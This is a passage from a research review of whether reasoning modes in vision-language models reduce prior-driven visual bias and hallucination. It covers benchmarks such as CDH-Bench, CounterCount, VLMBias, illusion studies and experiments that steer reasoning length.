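The wording of the yes/no questions makes their results hard to interpret. Chen, Hu and Luo (2026) point out in *When Model Priors Conflict with Visual Evidence* that the wording strongly favours "no" as the correct answer for altered pictures and "yes" for ordinary ones. A model that tends to answer "yes" to everything would therefore look biased towards the canonical answer, even if it had no expectations about how the pictured object normally looks. This makes the multiple-choice results better evidence.

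But they may not be very stable either. In the same later paper, Qwen3-VL-32B answered 66.5 per cent of the altered multiple-choice questions correctly on 230 of the 300 pairs. This was presumably the Instruct variant, since it could write at most 64 tokens. The score is 20 points above the Instruct result in the table and 6 above the Thinking result. The smaller set of pictures cannot explain the improvement over the Instruct result, because the model got 153 of the 230 right, which would beat the first study's 138 out of 300 even if it had failed on all 70 missing pairs. Differences in the prompt, the image size or the way the researchers extracted answers may be responsible. If the set-up can change one model's score this much, it may also account for some of the difference between two variants.

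Chen and colleagues also publish some of the reasoning. In one altered picture, a person holds up both hands, and one hand has six fingers. To count the fingers, Qwen3-VL-2B Thinking listed "thumb, index, middle, ring, pinky" and chose a wrong answer. That list names only the five fingers of a normal hand. Making a list may help with counting chess pieces, but listing fingers by name can reproduce the prior expectation of five. This is a single example from the smallest model, so it can't show how often such lists lead to errors.

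### Why sister models are a looser match than a switch

The gains on CDH-Bench are two to four times as large as the gain on CounterCount. The tests use different pictures and models. In addition, only the use of reasoning changes on CounterCount, whereas the Qwen3-VL variants compared on CDH-Bench also differ in their training. That training may have taught the Thinking variant to rely more on pictures even before it starts reasoning.

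A comparison of sister models can therefore show whether someone choosing between the two variants should expect fewer biased answers from the Thinking one, but it can't show how much of the difference the reasoning itself causes.

*In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) includes both kinds of comparison. The researchers mainly tested whether worked examples in the prompt reduce bias, but they also looked at reasoning. Their main set has 650 pictures that agree with the models' training priors and 510 that contradict them. The questions cover animals' legs and colours, the shapes of traffic signs, the direction an object faces and objects' relative positions. The researchers expected reasoning in words to help little with such visual tasks.

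The Instruct and Thinking variants of Qwen3-VL performed about equally well at both 4B and 32B. With thinking switched on, the small Gemma-4 model, E4B, improved, while the 31B model showed no consistent gain. CounterCount's thinking experiment also includes a small Gemma-4 model and the 31B one, so if the same pattern holds there, the average gain may come largely from the smaller models.

The Qwen3-VL result conflicts with CDH-Bench, where the Thinking variants at the same two sizes led by 13 and 14 points in multiple choice. But Wang and colleagues' test may have put reasoning at a disadvantage. They limited the models to 1,024 tokens with thinking on, a sixteenth of the limit on CounterCount, and marked any reply without an answer in curly brackets as wrong. A model that was still reasoning when it reached the limit would have failed the question regardless of what it had seen in the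 picture. The study also reports only overall accuracy for this comparison, with no bias rate. That accuracy includes pictures that agree with the prior, so it could partly hide a gain on the altered ones.

*Recompute or Reuse?* (2026) finds the Thinking variants worse, although it tests a different conflict, in which the picture disagrees with earlier text in the model's input rather than with a learned prior. On its measure of whether models use the picture, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 44.9 per cent as Instruct and 22.6 per cent as Thinking. At 32B the scores were 60.0 and 31.8 per cent. In a third pair, from the Kimi-VL family, the Instruct variant scored only 4.4 points higher.

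These results don't contradict CDH-Bench, because a model can override what it learned about hands in training and still be misled by a sentence in its input. They make it more plausible that the Thinking variants have difficulty correcting a false statement early in their own reasoning. But the model would have written that statement itself, so the effect may differ.

### Closed models

All the results so far that compare a model with reasoning on and off come from open models. CounterCount includes GPT-5.6 Luna and Sonnet 5, but only with reasoning off. No paper or company report up to early December 2026 appears to test a closed model from 2026 on altered pictures of familiar objects both with and without reasoning. It is therefore unknown whether the small gain on CounterCount also holds for the strongest current models.

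The nearest substitute is a study of optical illusions, *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder* (Watanabe, 2026), which tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 with and without reasoning. Watanabe drew 300 new pictures based on 25 well-known illusions. Some show the illusion, some show it reversed, and some are controls without the elements that cause it. For example, in the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, and the control has no arrowheads.

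Watanabe's comparison is cleaner than CounterCount's in one respect, because he used the same amount of randomness with thinking on and off. He asked each question 16 times in each of three wordings, for a total of 460,800 answers. The settings still differed in effort, which he set to low with thinking off and high with thinking on.

When asked which line is *actually* longer, or an equivalent question, Haiku gave the illusory answer 13 per cent of the time with thinking off and 3 per cent with it on. Sonnet almost never gave it in either mode (0.4 and 0.6 per cent), so thinking had almost no room to help. Haiku's improvement may not mean that reasoning overcame a bias. Textbooks explain that the lines in the Müller-Lyer illusion are equal, and in Watanabe's illusion pictures they are, so a model could answer correctly by recognising the figure and recalling the explanation. VLMBias avoids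 this problem by making the lines unequal.

Some controls are closer to counterfactual images, because they look like a famous figure but lack its effect. The Ouchi pattern, for instance, seems to shimmer because the rectangles in its centre and surround are oriented differently. In its control, all the rectangles have the same orientation. With thinking on or off, both models described this control as moving or shimmering in at least 94 per cent of calls. They described the control for the Pinna-Brelstaff rings the same way, and they called the control for the Fraser spiral a spiral although it had no twist. In the Kanizsa figure, notched discs suggest a triangle that isn't drawn. In its control, the notches face outwards so that no triangle should appear, but the models still reported one at least 90 per cent of the time.

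Thinking therefore made almost no difference where the familiar answer was wrong. In a check before the main experiment, Watanabe found that summaries of the models' reasoning named the illusion and its "typical" answer before the models replied, as one would expect if the reasoning begins by recalling the familiar answer. The evidence is limited because these questions ask how a figure *looks*, which is less clear-cut than how many legs an animal has, and because Watanabe did not test people on the same pictures. The models had little trouble with most of the other controls, perhaps because two plain lines no longer resemble a famous illusion.

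Other results suggest that thinking made Haiku more responsive to the picture. Watanabe asked which of two things looks longer, larger or lighter, and counted how often Haiku chose the side favoured by the illusion when it named a side. Because half the pictures had the illusion reversed, a model that ignored the picture would choose that side 50 per cent of the time. Haiku did so 54 per cent of the time with thinking off and 79 per cent with it on. The answers alone don't show whether it compared the two sides more carefully or noticed which way the arrowheads pointed and worked out what people usually report.

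### When thinking is on but changes little

A model with its thinking mode on does not always think. Watanabe let the models decide whether to think, and Haiku did so in 99 per cent of calls but Sonnet in only 31 per cent. Most of Sonnet's "thinking on" answers therefore involved no thinking, which would dilute any effect of thinking on the results. Comparing Sonnet's calls with and without thinking in that setting doesn't isolate the effect either, because Sonnet may think more often about harder or less familiar pictures.

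The same thing happens with open models. *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* (2026) tested how faithfully models copy altered text from images, a task in which they tend to "correct" odd spellings to the expected ones. When the researchers had already told the models not to correct anything, turning thinking on had minimal extra benefit for Qwen3-VL-4B and Qwen3.5-4B. Qwen3-VL-4B produced no reasoning tokens, and Qwen3.5-4B opened and closed its reasoning without writing anything in between. Because neither model reasoned, the result is weak evidence about whether reasoning would help with this task. A small average effect on other tests is similarly hard to interpret unless the researchers report how much reasoning the models wrote.

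Reasoning sometimes leads a model to the wrong answer. *Can LVLMs Uncover the Truth Behind Visual Illusions?* (2026) gives an example in which Qwen3.6, in thinking mode, produced a sophisticated but false explanation of an illusion and answered wrongly because of it. In another, Qwen3.5 confidently ruled out the correct option. These are selected cases, so they don't show how common such failures are.

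*Once Correct, Still Wrong* (2026) made a more systematic comparison by asking the same models, in English and Arabic, to give their reasons either before or after answering questions about pictures. Reasons that come after an answer can't change it, so this is close to comparing the same model with and without reasoning. The researchers conclude that reasoning first can make models read too much into a picture and rely more on cultural or conceptual priors, whereas answering first seems to tie the answer more closely to the image. The models included Qwen3-VL-32B Instruct and Gemma-3-27B, which reasoned only because they were prompted to. Models trained to reason may behave differently. On CounterCount, where the four models had such training, thinking helped slightly on average.

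## Hallucination tests of reasoning models and the models they were built from

Several studies compare an openly available vision-language model with versions that developers later trained to reason. In one, all eight reasoning versions hallucinated more than the original. The extra training may have caused this rather than the reasoning, and another team trained the same original model to reason in a way that reduced its hallucinations. These studies count many kinds of error together and don't report a rate for visual bias.

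### Qwen2.5-VL and eight reasoning versions

*More Thinking, Less Seeing?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested eight reasoning models built on Qwen2.5-VL, which answers without reasoning. The models had about 3 or 7 billion weights. Some were trained only with reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model writes many answers and training strengthens whatever led to the correct ones. The others learned to imitate worked examples before RL.

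Liu and colleagues found that every reasoning version of Qwen2.5-VL they tested did worse overall than the original model of the same size on five sets of questions about pictures (MMVP, MMEval-Pro, VMCBench, Bingo and MMHal). On four perception tests, the original scored highest, followed by the models trained only with reinforcement learning, then those also trained to imitate examples. The paper shows the original's scores only in charts, so the exact gap is unknown.

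In one example, a reasoning model counted three people in a picture of four. This is a hallucination, but probably not visual bias, because three people are no more usual than four. Unlike CDH-Bench, these tests don't separate visual bias from hallucinations like this one.

Liu and colleagues attribute the extra hallucinations to reasoning itself because the increase appears at both model sizes. That makes size an unlikely cause, but the training could still be responsible, since it can weaken skills it doesn't exercise. MM-R1, one of the models in the study, learned to reason from only 6,000 mathematical examples. Training on problems with pictures can also reward reasoning that doesn't use the pictures. *Understanding the Role of Hallucination in Reinforcement Post-Training of Multimodal Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-VL-3B became more accurate even when it was trained on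 geometry problems whose diagrams had been replaced with blank images.

### Steering the length of the reasoning

To test the effect of longer reasoning, Liu and colleagues changed its length from inside the models. As a model processes a token, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called a hidden state. The researchers sorted a model's answers into long and short ones and averaged the hidden states over the reasoning tokens in each group. Subtracting one average from the other gives a direction for each layer:

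direction = average state in long reasoning − average state in short reasoning

While the model wrote a new answer, they added a small multiple of this direction to its hidden states:

steered state = original state + α × direction

They varied α from −0.15 to 0.15, and higher values produced longer reasoning. They also tried two simpler methods, limiting the number of tokens and adding the word "Wait" so that the model would continue.

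Across five models and six test sets, accuracy usually rose with answer length at first and then fell. The best length was shorter for perception questions than for mathematics. But the steering may have changed more than length. If a model's long answers came mostly from difficult questions, the steering direction would also partly reflect difficulty or uncertainty.

When Liu and colleagues also left the reasoning section empty, the models did worse on perception questions than with normal reasoning. If the written reasoning had caused their deficit, removing it should have helped. The result better fits the idea that training had weakened the models' direct answers and that reasoning made up for part of the loss. However, an empty section was probably unlike anything in their training, which could have lowered accuracy by itself.

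### A score for reasoning and hallucination together

Because reasoning and perception are best at different lengths, Liu and colleagues proposed a score that covers the whole range, called RH-AUC. They measure a model's accuracy on reasoning questions (R) and on perception questions (H) at several lengths, rescale both to run from 0 to 1, and sort the results by R. The score is the area under the line that joins these points:

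RH-AUC = sum of (R₂ − R₁) × (H₁ + H₂) ÷ 2 over each pair of neighbouring points

Suppose R is 0, 0.5 and 1 at three lengths, and H is 1, 0.8 and 0. The first and second lengths contribute 0.5 × 1.8 ÷ 2 = 0.45, and the second and third contribute 0.5 × 0.8 ÷ 2 = 0.20, so the score is 0.65. A higher score is meant to show a better balance between the two abilities.

The researchers calculated it on RH-Bench, a set of 500 reasoning and 500 perception questions drawn from existing tests. OpenAI's GPT-4o graded the open answers to the perception questions from 0 to 6, and a grade below 3 counted as a hallucination. These are the results for the six 7B models:

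| Model | Training | Perception accuracy (%) | Average length on perception questions (tokens) | Reasoning accuracy (%) | RH-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-OneVision | Imitation, then RL | 55.7 | 163 | 44.2 | 0.46 |
| OpenVLThinker | Imitation, then RL | 59.2 | 188 | 48.9 | 0.54 |
| ThinkLite-VL | RL only | 63.3 | 110 | 50.4 | 0.52 |
| MM-Eureka | RL only | 62.0 | 140 | 54.0 | 0.55 |
| MM-R1 | RL only | 60.3 | 140 | 54.0 | 0.57 |
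| Ocean-R1 | RL only | 62.3 | 90 | 51.8 | 0.63 |

The RL-only models wrote less and were more accurate on perception questions, although their training data also differed. All the answers were short, so these results may not apply to newer models, which write much longer reasoning.

The RH-AUC scores all lie near 0.5, as one would expect if the researchers rescaled each model's results separately. In that case, a model would score 0.5 whether its perception fell or rose steadily as its reasoning improved. The rescaling would also hide a model's overall accuracy. ThinkLite-VL has the best perception accuracy in the table but the second-lowest RH-AUC. The published table doesn't include Qwen2.5-VL, so we can't tell from it whether reasoning training made the balance worse.

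### Less attention to the image

Liu and colleagues attribute the hallucinations to a loss of attention to the image. When a language model writes a token, it gives each earlier token a weight, called attention. These weights add up to one, so researchers can calculate the image's share. That share was smaller in a reasoning model than in its non-reasoning counterpart, and it fell further when the researchers steered the model towards longer reasoning. Using 300 photographs, Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) also found in *Seeing Through the Chain* that reasoning models gave less attention to the image than Qwen2.5-VL did.

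The image's share of attention also falls within a single answer. *Rethinking Visual Token Retention in Multimodal Reasoning* (2026) found, across several models and four test sets, that this share peaked within the first few tens of tokens and then declined. Attention to the model's own text kept rising.

*Look on Demand* (2026) points out that part of this decline occurs because the text grows and the image doesn't. *SPD-Faith Bench* (2026) shows the same decline in Qwen2.5-VL and the older LLaVA-1.5, so it isn't specific to reasoning models. The decline may be harmless if the model has already written down what it needs from the image.

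Experiments that change the image are better evidence of cause. In *More Thought, Less Accuracy?*, Tian, Zou and colleagues (2025) inserted the picture again at four points during the reasoning. Attention to it jumped each time, and average accuracy ended about 1.5 per cent above that of ordinary reasoning. GPT-5 classed 55 per cent of the errors in one model's wrong answers, those of Vision-R1, as failures of perception and 33 per cent as failures of logic. About a third of the perception errors disappeared when the model had to answer earlier. This figure overstates the benefit of early stopping, because Tian and colleagues tried several stopping points and counted an error as recoverable if any of them gave the right answer.

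*Reflection Anchors for Propagation-Aware Visual Retention in Long-Chain Multimodal Reasoning* (2026) measured how strongly chains of reasoning depended on the image by hiding it, adding noise to it or removing the region relevant to the question. Correct chains depended on the image more than incorrect ones. When the relevant region was removed, the measure was 0.022 for correct chains and 0.015 for incorrect ones. This supports a link between using the image and answering correctly, but an image that is hard to make out could cause both weak dependence and a wrong answer.

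### How errors pass from the reasoning to the answer

Fang and colleagues also examined whether hallucinations in the reasoning carry over into the answer. They had MM-Eureka and R1-OneVision describe photos, then checked the reasoning and the final description separately for objects that weren't in the photos. The description usually included such an object if the reasoning did, and almost never if it didn't.

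In *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Models*, Ma, Suo and colleagues (2026) found a correlation above 0.96 between the hallucination rates in R1-OneVision's reasoning and in its answers. To see where the errors arose, they divided the reasoning into passages, which GPT-5 labelled as associative or normal. Three graduate-level annotators checked the labels. An associative passage might go from a plate to a meal, then to a fork that isn't in the picture. These passages had about five times the hallucination rate of normal ones. The comparison may be partly circular, because a passage that mentions something absent may be more likely to be labelled associative.

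Neither study changed the reasoning to see whether the answer would change too, so a confusing photograph could have caused the errors in both the reasoning and the answer. Lyu and colleagues did change the reasoning in ten open reasoning models, by inserting one false sentence at the start, such as the wrong colour for a wall, and letting the model continue. They counted only questions that the model could answer correctly both without an inserted sentence and with a true one.

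On photographs of everyday scenes, the models gave the answer implied by the false sentence 46 per cent of the time and the correct answer 50 per cent of the time. After a neutral sentence, they were right 94 per cent of the time, so the interruption itself did little harm. When a written description replaced the image, they recovered from the false sentence 86 per cent of the time. The models varied widely, with Gemma-4-26B recovering on 84 per cent of the photograph questions and ERNIE-4.5-VL on 16 per cent.

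A false sentence in the reasoning can thus cause a wrong answer even when the model can read the picture correctly. The experiment doesn't show how often models write such sentences themselves, and a wrong wall colour isn't an error that comes from a learned prior.

The results also suggest that low attention to the image is not the main reason models accept the false sentence. In nine of twelve comparisons, models gave the image about as much attention when their reasoning accepted the sentence as when it corrected it. In two models, doubling the attention to the image or boosting it step by step changed the recovery rate by between −2.7 and +4.7 percentage points. The models attended to the image but rarely used it to correct the sentence.

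### Two remedies and what they changed

Fang and colleagues tried to reduce hallucinations by improving the models' reasoning. First, they removed the least informative tenth of the tokens from each model's own reasoning and trained the model on the rest. They then trained it to prefer reasoning that a stronger model, Qwen3-VL, had corrected. The rejected examples included the model's original reasoning and deliberately bad reasoning that they produced by hiding parts of the image or telling the model to invent details.

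Ma and colleagues instead changed how a model chooses words, without retraining it. For each candidate word, they calculated how widely its support is spread over the image:

E = −(sum of pᵢ × log pᵢ) ÷ log m

Here, *m* is the number of image tokens and *pᵢ* is the support from token *i*. E is near 0 when the support for a word comes mostly from one part of the picture, and near 1 when it is spread over the whole picture. The researchers treated a value above 0.5 as a sign of associative reasoning. At those points, they multiplied the probability of each candidate word by e^(−0.75E), which is 0.47 for a word with an E of 1 and 0.86 for a word with an E of 0.2.

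The table shows the percentage of image descriptions that mention at least one absent object, a measure called CHAIR-S.

| Model | Remedy | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-OneVision | Better reasoning (Fang) | 36.7 | 35.0 |
| Orsta-R1 | Better reasoning (Fang) | 40.7 | 35.3 |
| MM-Eureka | Better reasoning (Fang) | 44.0 | 40.0 |
| MM-R1 | Better reasoning (Fang) | 37.0 | 35.0 |
| ThinkLite | Better reasoning (Fang) | 41.7 | 38.0 |
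| GRIT-3B | Word choice (Ma) | 23.8 | 16.0 |
| PixelReasoner-7B | Word choice (Ma) | 22.0 | 15.4 |
| R1-OneVision | Word choice (Ma) | 23.2 | 15.8 |

The falls average 3.4 points for the first remedy and 7.3 for the second. But R1-OneVision started at 36.7 per cent in one study and 23.2 in the other, so the set-up has a large effect on this measure and the two remedies can't be compared directly. Fang and colleagues used 300 photographs, so R1-OneVision's fall of 1.7 points amounts to five descriptions.

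On its own, removing surplus words from the reasoning lowered the five models' average hallucination rate only from 40.0 to 39.4 per cent, and R1-OneVision's rate rose to 40.0 per cent. Most of the benefit came from the second stage, in which the models learned from corrected reasoning. When Ma and colleagues adjusted only the normal passages in PixelReasoner's reasoning, its rate barely changed, from 22.0 to 21.8 per cent, so most of the invented objects seem to enter in the associative passages.

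Fang and colleagues also used POPE, which tests whether a model can tell if a named object is in a picture. Half the correct answers are "yes". In the hardest version, the absent objects are ones that often appear with those shown, so relying on learned associations tends to produce the wrong answer. Of all these tests, this version comes closest to testing visual bias. The published accuracy and F1 scores (F1 combines missed objects and false alarms) imply that the five models said "yes" to only 2 to 8 per cent of the absent objects but missed 28 to 32 per cent of those present. Most of their "hallucinations" on this test were therefore objects they overlooked.

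The remedy raised accuracy on these questions by 0.4 to 2.2 points, but the same calculation shows that accuracy rose because the models found more of the objects that were present. All five also reported slightly more objects that were absent. On CounterCount, models often made the same kind of error, counting parts that an edit had removed, so a better POPE score gives little reason to expect less visual bias.

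### Reasoning training that reduces hallucination

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *ViCrit*, also trained Qwen2.5-VL to reason with reinforcement learning, but their version hallucinated less than the original. The difference is that they rewarded the model for finding errors in descriptions of pictures. They took detailed descriptions of about 200 words, written by people, and had GPT-4 change a few words in each so that one detail was wrong. The model had to reason in writing and then name the wrong words. The false details were plausible, so general knowledge would often not be enough to find them, and the model had to check the text against the picture.

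After training on 875,000 such examples, the 7B model mentioned absent objects in 25.2 per cent of its descriptions, down from 28.0, and the 72B model did so in 21.0 per cent, down from 26.4. The test used 500 photographs, so these drops amount to 14 and 27 descriptions. Average accuracy on eight general tests rose from 50.6 to 53.0 per cent for the 7B model and from 59.8 to 63.2 per cent for the 72B model.

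So reasoning training doesn't have to increase hallucination, even in the model family that Liu and colleagues studied. But the gain may come from practice in checking descriptions rather than from writing out the reasoning. Testing which explanation is right would require a version trained on the same task to answer without writing out its reasoning.

Wang and colleagues also built a test of 607 descriptions with one error each. On errors of number, training raised the 7B model's score from 12.5 to 38.8 per cent and the 72B model's from 26.3 to 40.0. Checking a stated count against a picture is much like the task a model faces when its prior favours "four legs". However, these images were not counterfactual, so a model could sometimes find the error from its prior alone, as when a description gives an ordinary dog five legs. After training, both models were worse at finding errors about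 spatial relations and about text in the picture. On text, the larger model's score fell from 54.4 to 25.3 per cent.

OpenAI's reasoning models did well on the same test without this special training. o1 found 45.8 per cent of the errors and o3 found 47.7 per cent, compared with 23.3 per cent for GPT-4o, which answers without reasoning. The models differ in more than reasoning, as did those tested on VLMBias, but the gap here is far larger. Written reasoning may help here, as with counting chess pieces, because the model has many things to check in turn.

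*HalluWorld* (2026) suggests that whether reasoning helps depends on the kind of question. The researchers tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 with and without extended thinking. Thinking reduced errors about directly observable facts from 2.8 to 1.1 per cent for Sonnet and from 3.7 to 1.7 per cent for Opus. But it increased errors about cause and effect from 19.7 to 24.0 per cent for Sonnet and from 20.1 to 25.2 per cent for Opus. The researchers suspect that careful reading can answer the factual questions, while the causal ones require the model to imagine what happens next, which gives it more chances to invent something. The test described each situation in text, so it doesn't measure vision.

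Some methods reduce errors by having the model reason before it sees the image. The survey *From Perception to Reasoning* (2025) describes one such method, VIC, which builds the chain of reasoning from the text alone and adds the image afterwards. According to the survey, this protects the reasoning from misleading visual details and improves accuracy. But in a counterfactual image, the unusual detail is the one that matters. A model that plans its reasoning before seeing a five-legged puma might look only for a front pair of legs and a back pair.

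## Results by amount of reasoning

On VLMBias, three reasoning models gave the canonical answer less often when they reasoned for longer. Their accuracy first rose with reasoning length, then fell. But the models determined their own reasoning length, so this pattern can't show whether longer reasoning reduces visual bias or harms accuracy. Experiments that do set the amount of reasoning have used text, or pictures that don't contradict a learned prior.

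### Length, accuracy and bias on VLMBias

Vo and colleagues compared the answers of o3, o4-mini and Grok-4 by the number of reasoning tokens behind them. As that number grew, accuracy climbed to a ceiling of about 40 per cent, which the models reached on only a subset of the questions, and then declined. The bias rate fell throughout. (When o4-mini could use image tools, its accuracy kept rising the longer it worked.)

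Past the peak, accuracy and the bias rate both fell as reasoning grew longer, so the share of answers that were neither correct nor the usual one rose by the sum of the two drops. Vo and colleagues suggest that a model that overthinks may consider several alternatives and so choose the usual answer less often.

### How often o3 reasoned at all

o3 used no reasoning tokens on 36.1 per cent of the questions, so its comparison with GPT-4.1 and Sonnet 3.7 partly reflected when it used reasoning, not just how much reasoning helped. This would make any benefit of reasoning look smaller. If reasoning raised o3's accuracy by 10 percentage points on the questions where o3 used it, its average accuracy over all questions would rise by only 6.4 points.

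Skipped reasoning can't explain most of o3's errors, though. The published task scores imply that o3 got about 23 per cent of its answers right, counting each answer equally. Even if o3 had been wrong every time it skipped reasoning, it would have been right in only 36 per cent of the cases in which it did reason, and the illusions inflate that figure.

Vo and colleagues think o3 probably skipped reasoning because it was overconfident in its prior knowledge. "How many legs does this animal have?" seems easy once a model recognises a puma, and the prior for "four" is strong. If answers given without reasoning turn out to be mostly canonical, there are two possible explanations. Answering immediately may make the model rely on its prior, in which case making it reason should help. Or a strong prior may cause both the skipped reasoning and the wrong answer, in which case the model might still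 answer "four" after reasoning at length.

### How question difficulty can produce the same curve

A model that sets its own reasoning length tends to write more on questions that are hard for it. Suppose it writes 500 tokens on each easy question and gets 40 per cent right, and writes 5,000 tokens on each hard question and gets 10 per cent right. Suppose also that length doesn't affect its answers. The table shows its accuracy in per cent, including the two combinations that nobody would observe.

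| | With 500 tokens | With 5,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Easy questions | 40 (observed) | 40 (not observed) |
| Hard questions | 10 (not observed) | 10 (observed) |

If a model spends 500 tokens on each easy question and 5,000 on each hard one, it might get 40 per cent of the easy questions right and 10 per cent of the hard ones. The extra 4,500 tokens need not be the cause of the lower accuracy, since the model might still get 40 per cent of the easy questions right if it spent 5,000 tokens on each. But a chart of accuracy against length would fall from 40 to 10 per cent, which would make the longer reasoning look harmful.

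The chart would look the same even if longer reasoning helped. For example, if the model would get only 5 per cent of the hard questions right with 500 tokens, longer reasoning doubles its score on them.

Differences between questions can also produce the rise at the start of the curve. Suppose there is a third group of questions, about familiar animals, which the model answers immediately and almost always gets wrong. Accuracy then rises from near zero to 40 per cent and falls to 10 per cent, even though the length of the reasoning still has no effect.

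VLMBias has groups much like these. o3 and o4-mini got 43 to 44 per cent of the chess-piece questions right and 50 to 51 per cent of the illusion questions, but less than 21 per cent on every other task. A set of answers mostly from the chess and illusion tasks would therefore score above 40 per cent, however long the answers were. Chess may well take a moderate amount of reasoning, since there are 32 pieces to list, and this alone could put a peak in the middle of the curve. Plotting a separate curve for each task would partly solve this problem, though questions within a task also differ in difficulty.

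The apparent benefit of longer reasoning, a falling bias rate, is as uncertain as the apparent harm. If models reason least where their priors are strongest, short reasoning will go with canonical answers even if reasoning does nothing to weaken a prior.

### What an experiment would have to fix

To find the effect of reasoning length, an experimenter would have to test one model on the same pictures at several levels of reasoning effort, keeping the question wording, image size, sampling settings and tool access the same. Each picture would need several runs at each level to average out random variation from sampling, and the ordinary pictures should go through the same test as a control.

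The analysis should then group answers by the effort level the experimenter set, not by how much the model wrote. A model on a high setting may write two lines about the puma and several pages about a Go board, so sorting its answers by length would again mix the effect of reasoning with the effect of question difficulty. The actual lengths are still useful for checking that the settings had an effect. The experimenter should also separately report answers cut off by a token limit.

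Small tests won't settle whether the amount of reasoning affects visual bias. Turning thinking on in CounterCount raised accuracy by about 4 percentage points. When accuracy is around 20 per cent, a difference of that size is only twice its standard error with 800 independent answers at each level of reasoning.

Vo and colleagues used pictures suited to testing visual bias but did not control how long the models reasoned. Liu and colleagues varied the length of reasoning by steering the internal activations of open models, but their tests did not separate visual bias from other errors.

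### Text experiments that set the length

Vo and colleagues cite two studies of language models as consistent with their curve. Both studies used only text, but the researchers controlled how long the models reasoned.

Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) tested nine reasoning models in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*. To vary the amount of reasoning, they gave Claude and open models a token budget and phrases such as "think harder" in the prompt, and ran OpenAI's models at low, medium and high settings. In one test, the prompt mentions two things, such as an apple and an orange, adds irrelevant statements about probability and then asks how many fruits there are. The answer is always two. Claude Opus 4 got almost everything right with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85 and 90 per cent as it reasoned for longer. o3 stayed about as accurate at every setting. When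 the distraction was Python code instead, Opus 4's accuracy fell to around 80 per cent with more reasoning, while o3's rose.

Another version is closer to visual bias because it words a trivial question like a famous puzzle. One item describes a room of people in which two may share a birthday, and the question is how many rooms there are. Opus 4 and DeepSeek's R1 became less accurate with larger reasoning budgets. Their reasoning often began by comparing the problem to the birthday paradox, then went through the complicated solution that the real paradox needs. o3 did better when extra distractions made the famous puzzle harder to recognise. A model could make a similar mistake with an image of a puma if it recognises the animal and recalls "four legs" instead of counting the legs in the image, and more reasoning would not necessarily prevent this.

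The researchers designed these tasks to reveal harm from long reasoning, and accuracy stayed high on standard arithmetic tests. The study therefore shows that more reasoning can strengthen a mistaken first impression in some models and on some questions, but not how common this is.

Another result from Gema and colleagues also bears on the VLMBias curve. They set no reasoning budget for R1, sampled five answers to each question and ranked them by length. On the fruit-counting test with five distractions in the prompt, accuracy fell from 70 per cent for the shortest answers to 30 per cent for the longest. Accuracy did not fall this way when they set the budget. Ranking answers to the same question removes differences in difficulty between questions, but reasoning may also run long because it has already gone wrong and the model keeps revising it. However, the requested budgets changed the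 actual length only modestly, so the budget experiment may have missed some harm from very long reasoning.

In *Does Thinking More always Help?*, Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) forced three small open models to reason for longer on three sets of mathematics problems. Whenever a model tried to finish reasoning, they blocked the end marker and inserted the word "Wait". They also shortened reasoning by capping the number of tokens. In one case, on school arithmetic problems, accuracy rose from 82.2 per cent at an average of 385 tokens to 87.3 per cent at 1,100, then fell to 70.3 per cent at 15,980.

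The intervention caused this effect, since the problems stayed the same. But forcing a small model to continue for 16,000 tokens on a school problem is very different from letting a model reason longer without being forced to. The repeated "Wait" may also suggest to the model that its previous answer was wrong.

### Wider guessing as an explanation

Ghosal and colleagues explain their curve by the spread of a model's answers. If a model's usual answer is wrong, a little more variety makes it hit the right one more often, but too much variety scatters its answers everywhere. They illustrate this with two bell curves, one for the model's answers and one for the score that each answer earns:

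expected score = 1 ÷ √(2πV) × exp(−d² ÷ 2V)

Here, *d* is the distance between the centres of the two curves and *V* is the sum of their variances. *V* grows as the answers spread out. If *d* is above zero, the score can rise until *V* equals *d*² and then falls, but if *d* is zero, the score only falls.

This reproduces both VLMBias curves when applied to visual bias. Suppose a model's answers about the five-legged puma centre on four. As the answers spread out, accuracy rises and then falls, because the correct answer, five, is one away from the centre. The bias rate falls from the start, since the canonical answer is four. The invented figures below come from a bell curve centred on four, with each answer rounded to a whole number.

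| Spread (standard deviation, in legs) | "Four" (canonical, %) | "Five" (correct, %) | Other answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 90 | 5 | 5 |
| 1 | 38 | 24 | 38 |
| 2 | 20 | 17 | 63 |

The model in this example never detects the fifth leg. It only becomes less confident in the answer "four", which at first looks like an improvement on both measures.

The bell curve doesn't fully explain the VLMBias results. Accuracy in the example peaks at about 24 per cent, well below the observed 40 per cent, and on chess pieces the reasoning models mostly replaced the standard count with the correct one, so some of their longer reasoning probably did involve better counting. Ghosal and colleagues tested their explanation only on mathematics, where one model's answers became more varied with each added "Wait". The same test on altered pictures would show whether repeated answers cluster around "five"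 or scatter.

Ghosal and colleagues propose that the same number of tokens is better used on several independent chains of reasoning, followed by a majority vote. On mathematics, this was up to 22 per cent more accurate than one long chain. However, voting is a poor way to correct a strong prior. If a model answers "four" in 60 per cent of its attempts and the correct "five" in 30 per cent, a vote over many attempts will almost always return "four".

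### High effort on visual tests from 2026

Recent vision tests suggest that extra reasoning helps much less with pictures than with text. These tests measure general perception, not how models handle images that contradict what they have learned, so they don't provide a bias rate.

In *An Exam for Active Observers*, Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2026) varied reasoning effort on ActiveVision, a set of 85 pictures covering 17 tasks. The tasks include counting separate patches of grassland in an aerial view, following a rope through its crossings and finding the differences between two panels. The researchers generated new shapes and positions for every picture, so a model has no usual answer to recall. A short description in words can't include all the details a model needs.

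With no reasoning, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 2 of the 85 questions, the same number as when the researchers left out the picture. At the highest reasoning effort it solved 9, or 10.6 per cent, the best result of any model working without tools. It used about 22,500 tokens per question and cost nearly 100 times as much as without reasoning. Three people averaged 96.1 per cent and took about half a minute per question. Reasoning effort made even less difference to the other models. Spending 31 times as much per question on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 did not make it more accurate, and it solved only 3 questions at its highest setting.

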